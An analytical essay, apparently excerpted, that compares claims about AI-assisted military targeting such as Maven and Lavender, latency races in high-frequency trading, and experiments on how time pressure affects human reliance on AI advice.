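The best-known figure about Maven is still Probasco's comparison of 20 people in the XVIII Airborne Corps with the 2,000 who staffed the 2003 Iraq targeting cell. The research team based the comparison on interviews with people in the corps, the Pentagon and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, and also watched one of the corps's exercises. The 2003 cell was fighting a war, whereas the corps was training and fired live rounds only at practice targets.

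*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites Probasco for a hundredfold cut in the time needed to target accurately, but Probasco compared numbers of staff.

According to CSIS, an anonymous NGA official in Manson's book said that language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. Together, that would be a fiftyfold gain. Manson's own figures fit the fivefold gain from language models. Maven could process around 1,000 targets a day before it had them and 5,000 a day with them, according to GZERO Media (2026).

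Manson's figures are targets per day. People sometimes confuse them with the army's hope of making 1,000 good decisions an hour, which Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then the NGA's director, repeated in May 2025. Five thousand targets a day is about 208 an hour, so the army's goal is nearly five times as high. Manson's figures also measure throughput, although the official spoke of speed.

Whitworth said in a speech that one unit's targeting cell had cut the time "from sensing to target engagement" from hours to minutes in a recent exercise (Breaking Defense, 2025). This covers more of the kill chain than most claims about speed, but Whitworth didn't name the unit or give exact times.

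In the Iran war, US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. CSIS says this is ten times what was possible before Maven, but doesn't say which earlier operation it used for comparison. Planners also had more time to prepare for the first day than for any later one. Manson told Hendrix that hitting 1,000 targets in a day "doesn't have to be because of AI".

The rate then fell. Over the first 38 days it averaged about 342 targets a day, by the White House's count. That is a third of what Maven could supposedly process before it had language models, and 7% of what it could process with them. Something other than the software must have limited the rate, perhaps the number of aircraft and weapons, or of targets worth hitting.

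Sankar made the most dramatic claim, that planning for 1,000 strikes in one day used to take 50 people two weeks and now takes one person four hours. That leaves 14.4 seconds for each strike, which is too little time for anyone to examine the evidence for a target, choose a weapon and check for nearby civilians. The claim makes sense only if other people do the checking before or afterwards, or if planners accept most of what the software proposes. If other people do the checking, a fair comparison would include their time.

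| Claim | Who made it | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| About 20 people match a cell that had more than 2,000 staff | Probasco, a researcher | Staffing, in exercises |
| Hours cut to minutes, from sensing to engagement | Whitworth, an official | Latency, for one unit in an exercise |
| Tenfold gain from computer vision, fivefold from language models | Anonymous official, in Manson's book | "Speed", without a definition |
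| 1,000 targets a day, then 5,000 | Manson, a journalist | Targets that Maven can process |
| More than 1,000 targets in 24 hours | US Central Command, an official source | Targets hit |
| One person plans 1,000 strikes in four hours; 50 people took two weeks | Sankar, a vendor | Staffing and planning time |

### Why the pressure falls on the reviewer

A simple example shows what happens to human review when software speeds up everything around it. Suppose that targeting takes 60 minutes, and that a person spends five of them reviewing the evidence. If software makes the other 55 minutes *s* times faster, the total time in minutes is

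5 + 55/*s*

| Speed-up of everything except review | Total time | Share spent on review |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 minutes | 8% |
| 10 times | 10.5 minutes | 48% |
| 100 times | 5.55 minutes | 90% |
| 1,000 times | 5.06 minutes | 99% |

Under Amdahl's law, the part of a process that isn't sped up limits how much faster the whole can become. If targeting takes an hour, including a five-minute review, making everything except the review 100 times faster makes the whole process only about 11 times faster. No software could make it more than 12 times faster while the review still takes five minutes. Going from 100 to 1,000 times faster would save another 30 seconds, while cutting the review to four minutes would save a full minute without the army having to buy anything. An officer ordered to shorten the kill chain will therefore look at the review next, even if nobody thinks it was ever too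 long.

Greater throughput has a similar effect. If Maven produces 1,000 targets a day and each gets a five-minute review, the reviews take about 83 hours, or the work of ten or eleven people on eight-hour shifts. At 5,000 targets a day, they take 417 hours and 52 people. A headquarters that keeps its original reviewers has to cut each review to one minute or leave 4,000 more targets unreviewed every day. Mobile targets in that backlog would have moved before anyone reviewed them. Hiring 41 more reviewers would avoid both outcomes, but it would cancel much of the staff saving that made the software attractive.

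There is some evidence, from one person's experience, that reviews do become hurried. Manson describes an army artillery targeter, at first a sceptic, who ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept" on potential targets with little idea why the software had flagged them. Accepting quickly may be reasonable when the target is an obvious tank in an empty field, but someone who can't see the reason for a detection has no good way to tell easy cases from hard ones. Palantir says that people remain responsible for selecting and approving targets, which could be true whether they spend ten minutes or ten seconds on each. To judge how carefully people review targets, outsiders would need to know how long each decision takes and how many sources staff use to confirm a target. Manson argues that the US military should disclose both.

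General Chris Donahue, who commanded the XVIII Airborne Corps during its early work for Ukraine, expects automation instead. "Ultimately all this stuff will become automated," he told Manson. If that includes review, the reviewer would no longer be the bottleneck.

Commanders could instead use some of the saved time for checking, as with the launcher described earlier. In this example, they could triple the review to 15 minutes and still finish in 15.55 minutes, nearly four times faster than before.

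### Israel, Ukraine and NATO

Israel's army has used two systems, Gospel and Lavender, in Gaza. Gospel recommends buildings and other sites to strike, and Lavender searches databases for people who may be fighters. Early press reports said officers had only seconds to decide on each person Lavender flagged. Kahn and colleagues think these reports were probably wrong. They attribute how the army used Lavender to the level of confidence that human commanders were willing to accept under Israel's rules of engagement.

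They base this on one news report from 2024 and don't give any review times themselves. Jon Bateman, a former Pentagon adviser, takes a harsher view in the conversation with Manson. Bateman thinks AI let Israel attack more targets than its military could responsibly process, but doesn't give any times either. How long officers spent on each name remains unsettled.

The two explanations may both be partly true, because a commander who accepts lower confidence in each target can leave reviewers less time per name without ordering them to hurry. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a strict confidence threshold produces 1,000 names, 5% of them wrong. A looser threshold doubles the list by adding another 1,000, of which 30% are wrong, so the number of wrong names rises from 50 to 350. If the army doesn't add reviewers, the same reviewers have half as long for each name and seven times as many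 mistakes to catch.

Ukraine's best-known system, Delta, combines data from battlefield sensors and lets soldiers search it. Kahn and colleagues list it with two other Ukrainian systems, GIS Arta and Kropyva, which also help to produce recommendations. These systems deal largely with what is happening at the front, so a reviewer can often check a target by looking at it. A few seconds of drone video may be enough to confirm a tank. Video can't show whether a man on Lavender's list belongs to an armed group, so a reviewer would have to read the intelligence about him and judge how reliable it is. A short review is therefore more worrying for Lavender than for Delta, even if both systems are equally accurate.

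Ukraine has also received targets from Maven. From 2022 the XVIII Airborne Corps used the system to find Russian equipment and passed the locations to Ukrainian forces as "points of interest", a name that avoided suggesting that the United States was choosing targets. On some days the corps sent 70, and on the busiest day it sent 267. Manson says that the Ukrainians sometimes acted within seconds of the Americans finding something. The Americans and Ukrainians divided the work, so a fast handover did not show how carefully either side had checked the target.

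European armed forces now have access to much the same software. Kraus reports that NATO bought its own version of Maven from Palantir in the spring of 2025. Buying the software doesn't provide the people needed to review the targets it identifies. The European general who told RUSI about wanting to identify 3,000 targets a day would need about 31 reviewers, each working an eight-hour shift, to spend five minutes on each target.

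## Why trading firms compete over microseconds

In high-frequency trading, no step in the decision cycle has to wait for a person. The deadline also depends on competitors. A strike on a missile crew has to happen before the crew leaves, but a trading firm has to reach the exchange before its rivals do, so its deadline gets earlier whenever they get faster.

### One race from start to finish

Suppose shares in a fund that tracks the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, are worth $50.00 each. On an exchange in New Jersey, a trading firm offers to sell 100 of them at $50.01 and to buy 100 at $49.99. It earns a cent a share whenever an ordinary investor accepts one of these offers. Economists say the firm provides liquidity, meaning that other people can trade immediately without looking for a partner.

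Then the price of S&P 500 futures, contracts that follow the same index, jumps in Chicago. The fund's shares are now worth $50.04, and the offer to sell at $50.01 is out of date. When the news reaches New Jersey, the firm's computer sends a message to cancel the offer. Five rival firms have received the same news, and their computers send orders to buy at $50.01. They mark these orders "immediate or cancel", so the exchange will drop any order it can't fill at once.

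The exchange processes messages about a share one at a time, in order of arrival. If the cancellation arrives first, its sender loses nothing and the five rivals receive notices that their orders have expired. If a rival's order arrives first, the rival buys 100 shares worth $50.04 each for $50.01 each and makes $3. The sender of the cancellation loses $3 and receives a notice that it was too late. Traders call this kind of latency arbitrage "sniping".

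All six firms learned the same thing at the same moment and drew the same conclusion. None had inside information or better judgement. Aquilina and colleagues point out that somebody would profit even if every firm had identical technology, because the exchange has to process one message first. If the six are equally fast, the owner loses five races out of six.

### Buying a head start

The news in this example has to travel about 1,200 kilometres. Light takes about 4 milliseconds (thousandths of a second) to cover that distance through air and about 6 through glass fibre, which slows it by a third. Trading firms therefore use chains of microwave towers, which send signals through the air in a nearly straight line. A two-millisecond lead is about 25 times as long as the average race in London.

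Firms pay for co-location, which means putting their computers in the same building as the exchange's. Deutsche Börse's *Insights into Trading System Dynamics* (2025) describes how this works in Frankfurt, where the company runs the share market Xetra and the futures and options exchange Eurex. It makes customers' cables the same length to within 35 centimetres, so that none has an advantage of more than 1.75 nanoseconds (billionths of a second). The exchange's own equipment accounts for at least 2,787 nanoseconds of the time between sending out market data and receiving a reply. In February 2025, around ten firms could reply in under 2,830 nanoseconds in the most active Eurex products, so their own systems added less than 43 nanoseconds, the time light takes to travel about 13 metres.

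Ordinary processors, which work through a list of instructions, are too slow for this, so firms use field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits an engineer can configure for a single task. *The need for speed*, a 2025 survey of the industry in the trade magazine Global Trading, reports that these chips cut response times from microseconds to tens of nanoseconds, and that some firms now design their own chips to go faster still. Most of the people it quotes sell such equipment. One of them, Stephane Tyc of McKay Brothers, which sells fast connections between markets, says an FPGA might save a firm nanoseconds while good transport can save it milliseconds. Tyc has a product to promote, but the Chicago example supports his point, because a better chip can't make up for receiving the news two milliseconds late.

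For firms in the same building, even reading a whole message takes too long. The price and quantity in a Eurex data message can arrive up to 100 nanoseconds after its first bit, so some firms begin sending an order before they know what the message contains, and decide whether they want the order while it is being sent. Deutsche Börse calls this speculative triggering. The unwanted orders put a heavy load on its system, so in July 2020 Eurex introduced a special address. Firms can divert unwanted orders there, and the network discards them.

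The French trading firm Mosaic Finance alleges that some rivals flooded Eurex with deliberately corrupted messages to get ahead in the queue. It puts other traders' losses at €75 million, according to Global Trading's *Eurex denies getting swamped by “corrupted” messages as HFT dispute escalates*. Eurex denies the allegation. It later announced that it would count messages towards its limits differently from April 2026. Traders described the change as a ban on the disputed technique, according to Global Trading's *Eurex’s frames-to-packet switch amounts to a CST ban, sources say*.

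### Why the prize does not shrink

Trading firms keep competing to be faster even once all of them are fast. Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim explain why in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015), using a model of a single share whose value everyone can see.

Investors arrive at random, λ_invest times a minute on average, and each buys or sells one share. The share's value jumps up or down λ_jump times a minute on average. The original model lets the jumps vary in size, but here every jump has size J to simplify the algebra. A trading firm posts an offer to sell at h above the value and an offer to buy at h below it. The distance h is the half-spread, which an investor pays to trade at once.

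Consider a firm that is too slow ever to cancel in time. It earns h from each investor. At each jump, a sniper takes J − h from it. The firm breaks even when

λ_invest·h = λ_jump·(J − h)

If h were larger, another firm could undercut it and still make money. If h were smaller, the firm would lose money and stop posting offers. With 3 investor trades and one 4-cent jump a minute, the equation becomes 3h = 4 − h, so h is 1 cent. Investors pay 3 cents a minute in total, and snipers take all of it.

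The half-spread is the same if the firm posting offers is as fast as the snipers. Suppose there are N equally fast firms, of which one posts offers and the others snipe. Each sniper wins one race in N and so earns 3/N cents a minute. The firm posting offers collects 3 cents a minute from investors, but it cancels in time in only one race in N and loses the rest to snipers. It also ends up with 3/N cents a minute, so no firm has a reason to switch roles.

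Suppose each firm pays 0.5 cents a minute for the towers, chips and engineers that make it fast. New firms will keep joining until 3/N falls to 0.5, at N = 6.

| Cents a minute | Slow firm posting offers | Fast firm posting offers | Each of five snipers |
|---|---|---|---|
| From investors | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| From races | −3 | −2.5 | 0.5 |
| Cost of speed | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Left over | 0 | 0 | 0 |

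In the equation, the prize depends on how often and how far prices jump and on how much investors trade, but not on latency. If all six firms cut their response time from a millisecond to a microsecond, the value will still jump by 4 cents once a minute, each jump will still leave an offer 3 cents out of date, and each firm will still win one race in six. If keeping up cost each firm 1 cent a minute instead of 0.5, three firms would drop out, but investors would still pay the same 3 cents.

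Budish, Cramton and Shim studied how firms profit from brief gaps between the price of S&P 500 futures and the price of a fund that tracks the index. A typical gap lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011, but the typical profit per unit traded hardly changed. They estimated that this trade alone was worth about $75 million a year.

*Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), a review of research on how markets work, compares the race to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player's best choice leaves all of them worse off. If the six firms agreed to stay equally slow and spend nothing on speed, each would keep its 0.5 cents a minute as profit. But a firm that broke the agreement could win every race, collecting 3 cents a minute while spending 0.5. The two armed forces in the earlier example would both keep their safety check if each could trust the other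 to do so. Trust doesn't help the trading firms, because a firm has the most to gain from becoming fast when it is certain its rivals will stay slow.

### What the races cost investors

The model can't show how large the prize is in real markets. Aquilina and colleagues estimated it from the London messages, which include the failed attempts that reveal a race.

The researchers counted a cluster of messages as a race if it met four conditions. At least two participants had to act on the same share at the same price and on the same side of the market. They had to be either all snipers or a mix of snipers and firms trying to cancel. At least one had to succeed and at least one had to fail. The second message had to arrive so soon after the first that its sender could not have been reacting to it. To find that limit, the researchers added the time the exchange took to answer the first message,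 typically about 150 microseconds, to the fastest reaction they had observed from any firm, 29 microseconds. They capped the total at 500 microseconds.

By this definition, the average share in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest UK-listed companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. Together they lasted 0.043 seconds of an eight-and-a-half-hour trading day but accounted for about 22% of the day's trading by value. The average race was worth about £2. Roughly a fifth of races had lost money a second later, so the signals that triggered them were not always right. Profits across the 350 shares in the study came to about £132,000 a day.

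Six firms accounted for more than 80% of wins and more than 80% of losses. That fits the model, in which a fast firm wins one race and loses the next. But snipers won about 90% of races, more than they would if the firms were equally fast, given that the average race had only about three participants. Many of the outdated offers belonged to slower firms that had little chance of cancelling in time. Firms outside the top six posted 58% of the offers that snipers took. Much of the money therefore passed from slower traders to a few fast ones, and the slower traders had to recover it from investors through a wider spread.

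The researchers describe race profits as a tax equal to about 0.5 basis points (0.005%) of the value of trading outside races. An investor who trades £10,000 of shares pays about 50p, and a pension fund that trades £1 billion a year pays about £50,000. The estimate implies that investors' trading costs would fall by 17% if exchanges eliminated the races.

These results depend heavily on how close together two messages must be to count as a race:

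| Longest gap allowed | Trading that takes place in races | Tax, in basis points | Saving if races ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 microseconds | 13% | 0.30 | 9% |
| Main method, about 200 on average | 21% | 0.53 | 17% |
| 500 microseconds | 35% | 0.92 | 28% |
| 3 milliseconds | 44% | 1.31 | 42% |

A short time limit misses races that a slower firm entered and lost, while a long one includes firms that may have been reacting to something else. No limit counts a firm that sees it is too late and sends nothing. The main method is a reasonable compromise, though the true cost could easily be half or twice the estimate.

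The best-known figure, $5 billion a year worldwide, warrants the most caution. It comes from applying the London tax to the volume of shares traded on the world's exchanges in 2018, and has a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion. Markets in other countries may have more or fewer races than London. US shares, for example, trade on many competing exchanges, so a price change on one can leave outdated offers on all the others. The total also excludes futures, government bonds and currencies, which have races of their own.

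### What has changed since 2015

The London messages date from August to October 2015, and newer data show that firms have become faster. In London, the message that arrived first lost about 4% of races because of small random delays inside the exchange's system. Deutsche Börse, in Frankfurt, has removed most of this randomness from its order network. In its 2025 measurements, a message that reached a network switch more than three nanoseconds after another never overtook it. Firms therefore have a reason to pay for a lead that chance might have cancelled out in London, because it can now decide a race in Frankfurt.

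Global Trading analysed 2.3 billion orders for futures on the DAX, the main German stock index. The proportion that firms changed within a millisecond rose from 11% in 2019 to more than 17% in 2024. *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (Maciejewski, 2026) followed more than a year of trading in a leading Chicago futures contract. The exchange's computer often processed transactions less than a microsecond apart. The traffic after trades looked like a race, but Maciejewski leaves open why the orders arrived so close together.

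*Bridging the Reality Gap in Limit Order Book Simulation* (2026) models a market where events commonly occur about 29 microseconds apart. High-frequency firms need only a few microseconds to decide, so network travel and the exchange's own processing account for nearly all of that time.

Researchers without access to failed messages can still count opportunities to race. *Data-Driven Measures of High-Frequency Trading* (2026) counts an opportunity whenever the midpoint between the best buying and selling prices moves more than a cent beyond the previous best offer. This measures how often an offer could have become outdated, but not whether anyone raced for it or what they won. None of these newer measurements replaces the 2015 estimate of the cost.

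### Whether fast trading helps investors

Defenders of high-frequency trading say that investors pay far less than they did when people matched orders on trading floors, and the evidence supports them. In 2003 the New York Stock Exchange began publishing its best prices automatically, switching shares over in stages. *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* (Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld, 2011) compared shares that had switched with shares that had not. Automation brought more algorithmic trading, and spreads narrowed, especially for large companies. Posted prices also reflected new information better.

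Aquilina and colleagues accept that electronic trading has cut costs overall, but add that most of the fall seems to have come between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s, when firms still measured their response times in milliseconds or longer. Replacing people with computers probably brought most of the benefit, and evidence from 2003 is little help in judging whether investors gain when a computer's response time falls from ten microseconds to one.

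Two studies of faster connections reached apparently opposite conclusions. *Trading Fast and Slow* (Brogaard et al., 2015) examined an optional upgrade to the Stockholm exchange's co-location service. The firms that bought it were mainly ones that post offers, and they used the speed to avoid being sniped. Trading became cheaper across the market, including for those who had not upgraded. *Every Cloud Has a Silver Lining* (Shkilko and Sokolov, 2020) examined the effect of rain between Chicago and New York. Heavy rain disrupts microwave links, and trading costs fell when the firms that owned those links temporarily lost their speed advantage.

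The model helps reconcile the two. Extra speed lets a firm that posts offers cancel them in time more often, so it can quote a narrower spread. Faster snipers have the opposite effect. In Stockholm, the buyers of extra speed were mostly firms that post offers, while the microwave links seem to have served mainly snipers. The same firm can play both roles, though, and an exchange that sells a faster cable can't control how the customer uses it. Proposals such as batch auctions and speed bumps are therefore meant to protect posted offers without giving up automated trading.

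Prices that reflect news within a minute rather than a day are useful to investors and to companies raising money, but it is hard to think of anyone outside the race who would make a better decision because a price was right ten microseconds earlier. According to *Tracking High-Frequency Trading Activity in China and Its Effects on Market Quality* (2026), small investors on the Shenzhen exchange rely mainly on prices that refresh every three seconds. That interval is almost 38,000 times as long as the average London race.

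### Where AI comes in

The fastest part of trading has little room for AI. According to Global Trading, neural networks can be too computationally demanding for the most time-critical step between receiving data and sending an order, but can help with slightly less urgent decisions. A chip that performs one step every two nanoseconds completes about 21 steps in the 43 nanoseconds that separate Eurex's fastest firms from the physical minimum. That is enough to compare two numbers, or to run a very small model that multiplies a few inputs by fixed weights and adds them up. Firms keep the details private, so there is little public evidence of which models they run at this stage.

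A larger model can still affect the outcome by running before the race starts. As a hypothetical example, it might estimate that the fund's shares rise by 8 cents when the futures rise by a point, and update that estimate every second. The chip stores the latest estimate, and when the futures move, it only has to multiply the move by that number.

Firms use most of their AI to forecast prices over longer periods. XTX Markets, a London firm, trains its forecasting models on a supercomputer in Iceland and is building a complex in Finland that will cost more than $1 billion, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The Billionaire Math Geek Who Turned AI Into a Money-Printing Machine*. The newspaper reports that physics now keeps firms from getting much faster, so they compete to be smarter.

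The US firm Jane Street runs tens of thousands of GPUs, the chips used to train AI models, and expects to have hundreds of thousands. It wants a new data centre partly to train its own models to predict asset prices. These details come from Bloomberg's reporting, which 杨 summarises in Chinese in *报道：Jane Street拟自建数据中心以应对算力短缺*. Jane Street can make thousands of trades in seconds, but it also holds positions for hours or weeks. Over such periods, it makes no meaningful difference if a model takes a full second to produce a forecast. Hudson River Trading and Optiver, both known for speed, now have AI laboratories too, according to The Business Times' *Quant firms are racing to fund PhDs*.

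When trading firms all have the same information, the first to act wins, so a faster cable makes money. A firm whose model detects something that other firms' models miss does not need to act first, at least until those firms catch up. If many firms train similar models on similar data, they will reach the same forecast at about the same time, and speed will decide who profits from it.

Better forecasts could also help investors. Suppose the firms posting offers in the earlier model could foresee half of all jumps and withdraw their offers in time. They would then lose money on only one jump every two minutes. The equation becomes 3h = 0.5 × (4 − h), and the half-spread falls from 1 cent to about 0.57 cents. If other traders have the better forecasts, the firms posting offers lose more often and must widen the spread. AI can therefore lower or raise trading costs, as speed can.

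Language models are useful when information comes as text. *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?* (Lopez-Lira and Tang, 2023) asked a general-purpose chatbot whether news headlines were good or bad for a company's shares. Its answers helped predict how the shares moved afterwards, particularly for small companies and after bad news. Trading firms also train their own language models. McMurray writes in *The GPU and compute stacks of major quant trading firms, ranked* that firms use these models to find signals in messy data that do not fit easily into a conventional trading model.

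A language model is far too slow for a race. If it took a tenth of a second to read a headline, more than 1,200 average races could run one after another in that time. When a central bank announces an interest rate, a simple program that looks for the number will act first. A language model has the advantage when the meaning is harder to extract, as in a long court ruling or a company's answers to analysts. Even if it takes several seconds, it can be quicker than any person who has to read the whole document.

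### What people still decide

People decide what the algorithms are for at an ordinary human pace. Vincent Akkermans, a senior developer at Optiver until 2018, told Global Trading that the developers sat on the trading floor. Akkermans began the day by listening to the traders' briefing, then collected requirements from traders and compliance staff before working on the software. Such teams choose which markets to enter, which data to trust and what limits to place on the software's trading.

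Firms can also choose to depend less on being first. Alex Gerko, who founded XTX, regards the speed race as wasteful and has lobbied for speed bumps. "We decided we're just not a part of this game," Gerko told students in 2019. XTX became one of the most profitable firms in the business, though it still has to respond quickly enough to avoid being sniped.

A firm has even more freedom over how long it tests new software. Rivals determine how fast an order must reach the exchange, but engineers can take another day to check a new version of the algorithm. The delay costs at most what the improvement would have earned that day. Skipping the test can cost much more, because a faulty algorithm sends orders as quickly as a sound one.

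## How people decide when an AI advises them and time is short

Nobody reviews a high-frequency order before it goes out, but an officer still approves each strike, often with a software recommendation already on the screen. When time is short, accepting the recommendation is easier than checking it. Researchers have tested how cadets, pathologists, programmers and members of the public handle this kind of choice, and the results only partly agree.

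### The speed–accuracy trade-off

People who answer sooner tend to make more mistakes. A simple curve describes this speed–accuracy trade-off:

A(t) = A_max − (A_max − A_0) × e^(−t/τ)

A(t) is the chance of being right after t seconds, A_0 is the chance of being right by guessing, and A_max is the highest chance a person could reach with unlimited time. The smaller τ is, the faster the person approaches that limit. Suppose an analyst must decide whether a vehicle is a missile launcher. A guess is right half the time, so A_0 is 50%. With invented values of 95% for A_max and 10 seconds for τ, the analyst is right 78% of the time after 10 seconds, 89% after 20 and 93% after 30.

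Now suppose an AI that is right 90% of the time offers advice. Working alone, the analyst needs 22 seconds to do as well, so whether it is sensible to accept the advice unexamined can depend on the deadline. Accepting it is 12 percentage points more accurate than working alone for 10 seconds, but five points less accurate than working alone for a full minute.

An analyst who compares the advice with the evidence might do better than either, but that takes time too. Accepting a box the software has drawn takes one click, while checking that it is around the right thing means studying the picture, which is most of the work of deciding without the box.

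Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, work out when a rational person would accept. Let p be the chance that the AI is right and h the chance that the person would be right after doing the work. A right answer brings a gain G, a wrong one brings a loss L, and the work costs an effort c. Accepting is worth pG − (1 − p)L, and doing the work is worth hG − (1 − h)L − c. Accepting is at least as good when

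p ≥ h − c/(G + L)

If the AI is right 90% of the time (p), the person would be right 95% of the time (h), and the gain from a right answer (G) and the loss from a wrong one (L) are both 1, accepting the AI's answer is the better choice once the effort it saves reaches 0.1, a tenth of the value of a right answer. This holds even though the AI makes twice as many mistakes as the person would. If L is 19 instead of 1, the effort saved has to reach 1.

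A deadline raises c, because a reviewer who spends five minutes on one target has five minutes less for the others. The result also depends on whose gains and losses go into the formula. The reviewer makes the effort, while people near the target suffer most of the harm from a wrongful strike. If superiors count how many targets a reviewer clears and nobody reports back on the wrong ones, L is small for the reviewer, who has good reason to accept nearly everything.

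Holstein and colleagues tested different incentives on 180 people, who identified objects in 30 distorted pictures with an AI's help. One group earned 6 pence for each right answer, however they reached it. A second earned 3 pence, plus 3 more for getting the answer without the AI. A third earned 3 pence, plus 6 more for getting the answer without the AI, but only on pictures where the AI was unsure. This targeted bonus made people less likely to follow bad advice and improved their results. The bonus on every picture led people to pursue the extra money at the expense of accuracy. All three groups had the same five-minute limit, so the experiment doesn't show the effect of time pressure.

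### Following bad advice and rejecting good advice

Automation bias can lead people to act on a machine's wrong advice (an error of commission) or to miss a problem because the machine raised no alert (an error of omission). Algorithm aversion is the opposite failing of rejecting correct advice, as the crew of the USS Vincennes did before shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

Kahn and colleagues looked for errors of commission and algorithm aversion among 236 US Army cadets at West Point and 702 members of the public of similar age and education, from nine countries. Participants had 10 or 7 seconds to classify an aircraft as friendly or enemy from the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. They then received a recommendation, which they were told came from either an AI or a human analyst, and could keep or change their answer. The researchers randomized whether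 the advice was right. The figures below cover AI advice in the easier rounds, where the picture showed enough to classify the aircraft.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Counted as rejecting right advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Switched to a wrong answer, as a share of rounds with wrong advice (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |

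The 3.9% and 9.0% are shares of all these rounds, including those where the AI was right and this mistake was impossible. The last row is a better measure of how often wrong advice changes someone's mind. It also adjusts for differences between the groups, such as age, sex and background in AI.

The 44.4% and 45.1% probably overstate how often people rejected good advice, because the researchers counted people as following the advice only if they switched to it. A cadet who chose correctly, saw the AI agree and kept the same answer therefore seems to count as rejecting right advice. The totals fit this reading, since about 258 of the cadets' 516 rounds had right advice and the researchers counted 229 rejections. The cadets had classified 77% of aircraft correctly during practice, so they probably agreed with the AI from the start in most of those 229 rounds. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge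 that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

The result for automation bias is more reliable, though the comparison between the groups has weaknesses. During practice, the public classified only 52% of aircraft correctly, barely better than chance, and people who are guessing have little reason to prefer their own answer to an AI's. The cadets still did better after an adjustment that included practice scores, but the researchers surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025. The difference may come from training at West Point or from three more years of experience with AI.

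The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been tested extensively as when told that testing was still under way. The public hardly reacted to this information. Kahn and colleagues take the cadets' response as a sign of well-judged trust, but in the experiment, what participants were told about testing had no connection with whether the advice was right. Outside the laboratory, responding to claims about testing helps only if those claims are true.

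The experiment does not isolate the effect of time pressure. Everyone who received advice had to classify the aircraft under a time limit, so there is no untimed group for comparison. The practice rounds had no time limit, but they did not include advice. Comparing the harder rounds with the easier ones does not isolate the effect either, because the pictures were also harder.

### What a clock changes

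Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, measured the effect of hurry by giving the same kind of advice to people with and without a time limit. The participants were 316 members of the public, who spent 20 minutes prescribing medicines to imaginary aliens. Each puzzle had rules linking symptoms to medicines, with one best answer, which scored full marks, and a second-best, which scored half. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, the second-best 20% and a wrong one 20%, so anyone who always followed it would score 70%.

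| | Score, without and with timer | Seconds per puzzle, without and with timer | Followed wrong or second-best advice, without and with timer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 66%, 51% | 86, 44 | – |
| Advice shown first | 77%, 74% | 76, 41 | 41%, 59% |
| Advice shown after the person's own answer | 79%, 76% | 79, 55 | 36%, 44% |

When the advice came first, hurried people were much more likely than unhurried people to follow poor advice. Their average score per puzzle hardly fell, because most of the advice was good and following it saved time, but they lost more points in the same period. In 20 minutes, an unhurried person would finish about 16 puzzles, score 12 points and lose about four. A hurried person would finish about 29, score nearly 22 and lose between seven and eight. This is clearly an improvement in a game, but in targeting each lost point might be a strike on the wrong vehicle,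 and it would be hard to justify about twice as many wrong strikes by the larger number of correct ones.

The timer counted down from a recommended 60 seconds for each puzzle. When it reached zero, the numbers only turned red, and people could carry on. The timer still cut the time they spent on each puzzle by almost half when the advice came first. An organisation can therefore make people hurry with an on-screen timer, even when no opponent has set a deadline.

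People can also keep hurrying after a time limit is removed. In an earlier experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without a timer, and they kept working fast in the untimed blocks that followed timed ones. Perhaps for that reason, the timer made no statistically significant difference to how often they followed poor advice. If targeting staff behave the same way, those who spend a morning on fleeting targets may review a building too quickly in the afternoon.

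Some people followed poor advice much more often than others, and they tended to keep doing so throughout. Swaroop and colleagues split participants in half by this tendency. The half that followed poor advice less often scored higher than both the AI alone and people working without it, even under time pressure. The other half did not reliably beat the AI. When people in that half were hurried, showing them the advice only after they had answered raised their score on hard puzzles from 55% to 70%, but on easy puzzles it mostly slowed them down.

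### Experts under time pressure

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, ran a similar test with 28 trained pathology experts. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate to help. Half of the images in each session had a time limit.

The researchers measured reliance on a scale from 0, for ignoring the advice, to 1, for adopting it fully. Average reliance was 0.48 without a time limit and 0.54 with one. For example, if an expert first estimates 40% and the AI suggests 60%, a reliance of 0.48 would move the estimate to 49.6%, and 0.54 would move it to 50.8%. If 40% was right, the extra reliance makes the error about an eighth larger.

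Rosbach and colleagues found that wrong AI advice overturned experts' correct earlier judgements at a rate of about 7%. A time limit did not make this more frequent, but it did make the resulting errors larger. Overall, the AI improved the experts' accuracy and reduced the harm done by hurrying. Experts with more professional experience relied on it less.

A reliance of around 0.5 can be reasonable, since averaging two estimates is usually sensible when the adviser is about as good as the person and estimates independently. Rosbach and colleagues cite research showing that people typically move only about 30% of the way towards advice, so these experts gave the AI more weight than people usually give an adviser. Some of the measured change may have come from looking at the same image again after two weeks, since experts don't always repeat their own estimates exactly.

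### Why the studies disagree

Studies differ on whether time pressure makes people rely more or less on machines. Rosbach and colleagues cite one by Rice and colleagues that found more reliance and another by Rieger and Manzey that found less. The effect may depend on which answer takes effort to abandon.

Hurried people have little time to move away from their starting point, which is the AI's advice if they see it first and their own answer if they have already given one. In an experiment by Cao and colleagues, described by Swaroop and colleagues, participants answered, saw the AI's advice and could then revise. Giving them less time to revise usually made them rely on the AI less, which supports this explanation. But it doesn't explain why hurried people in the alien experiment followed poor advice slightly more often even when they had answered first.

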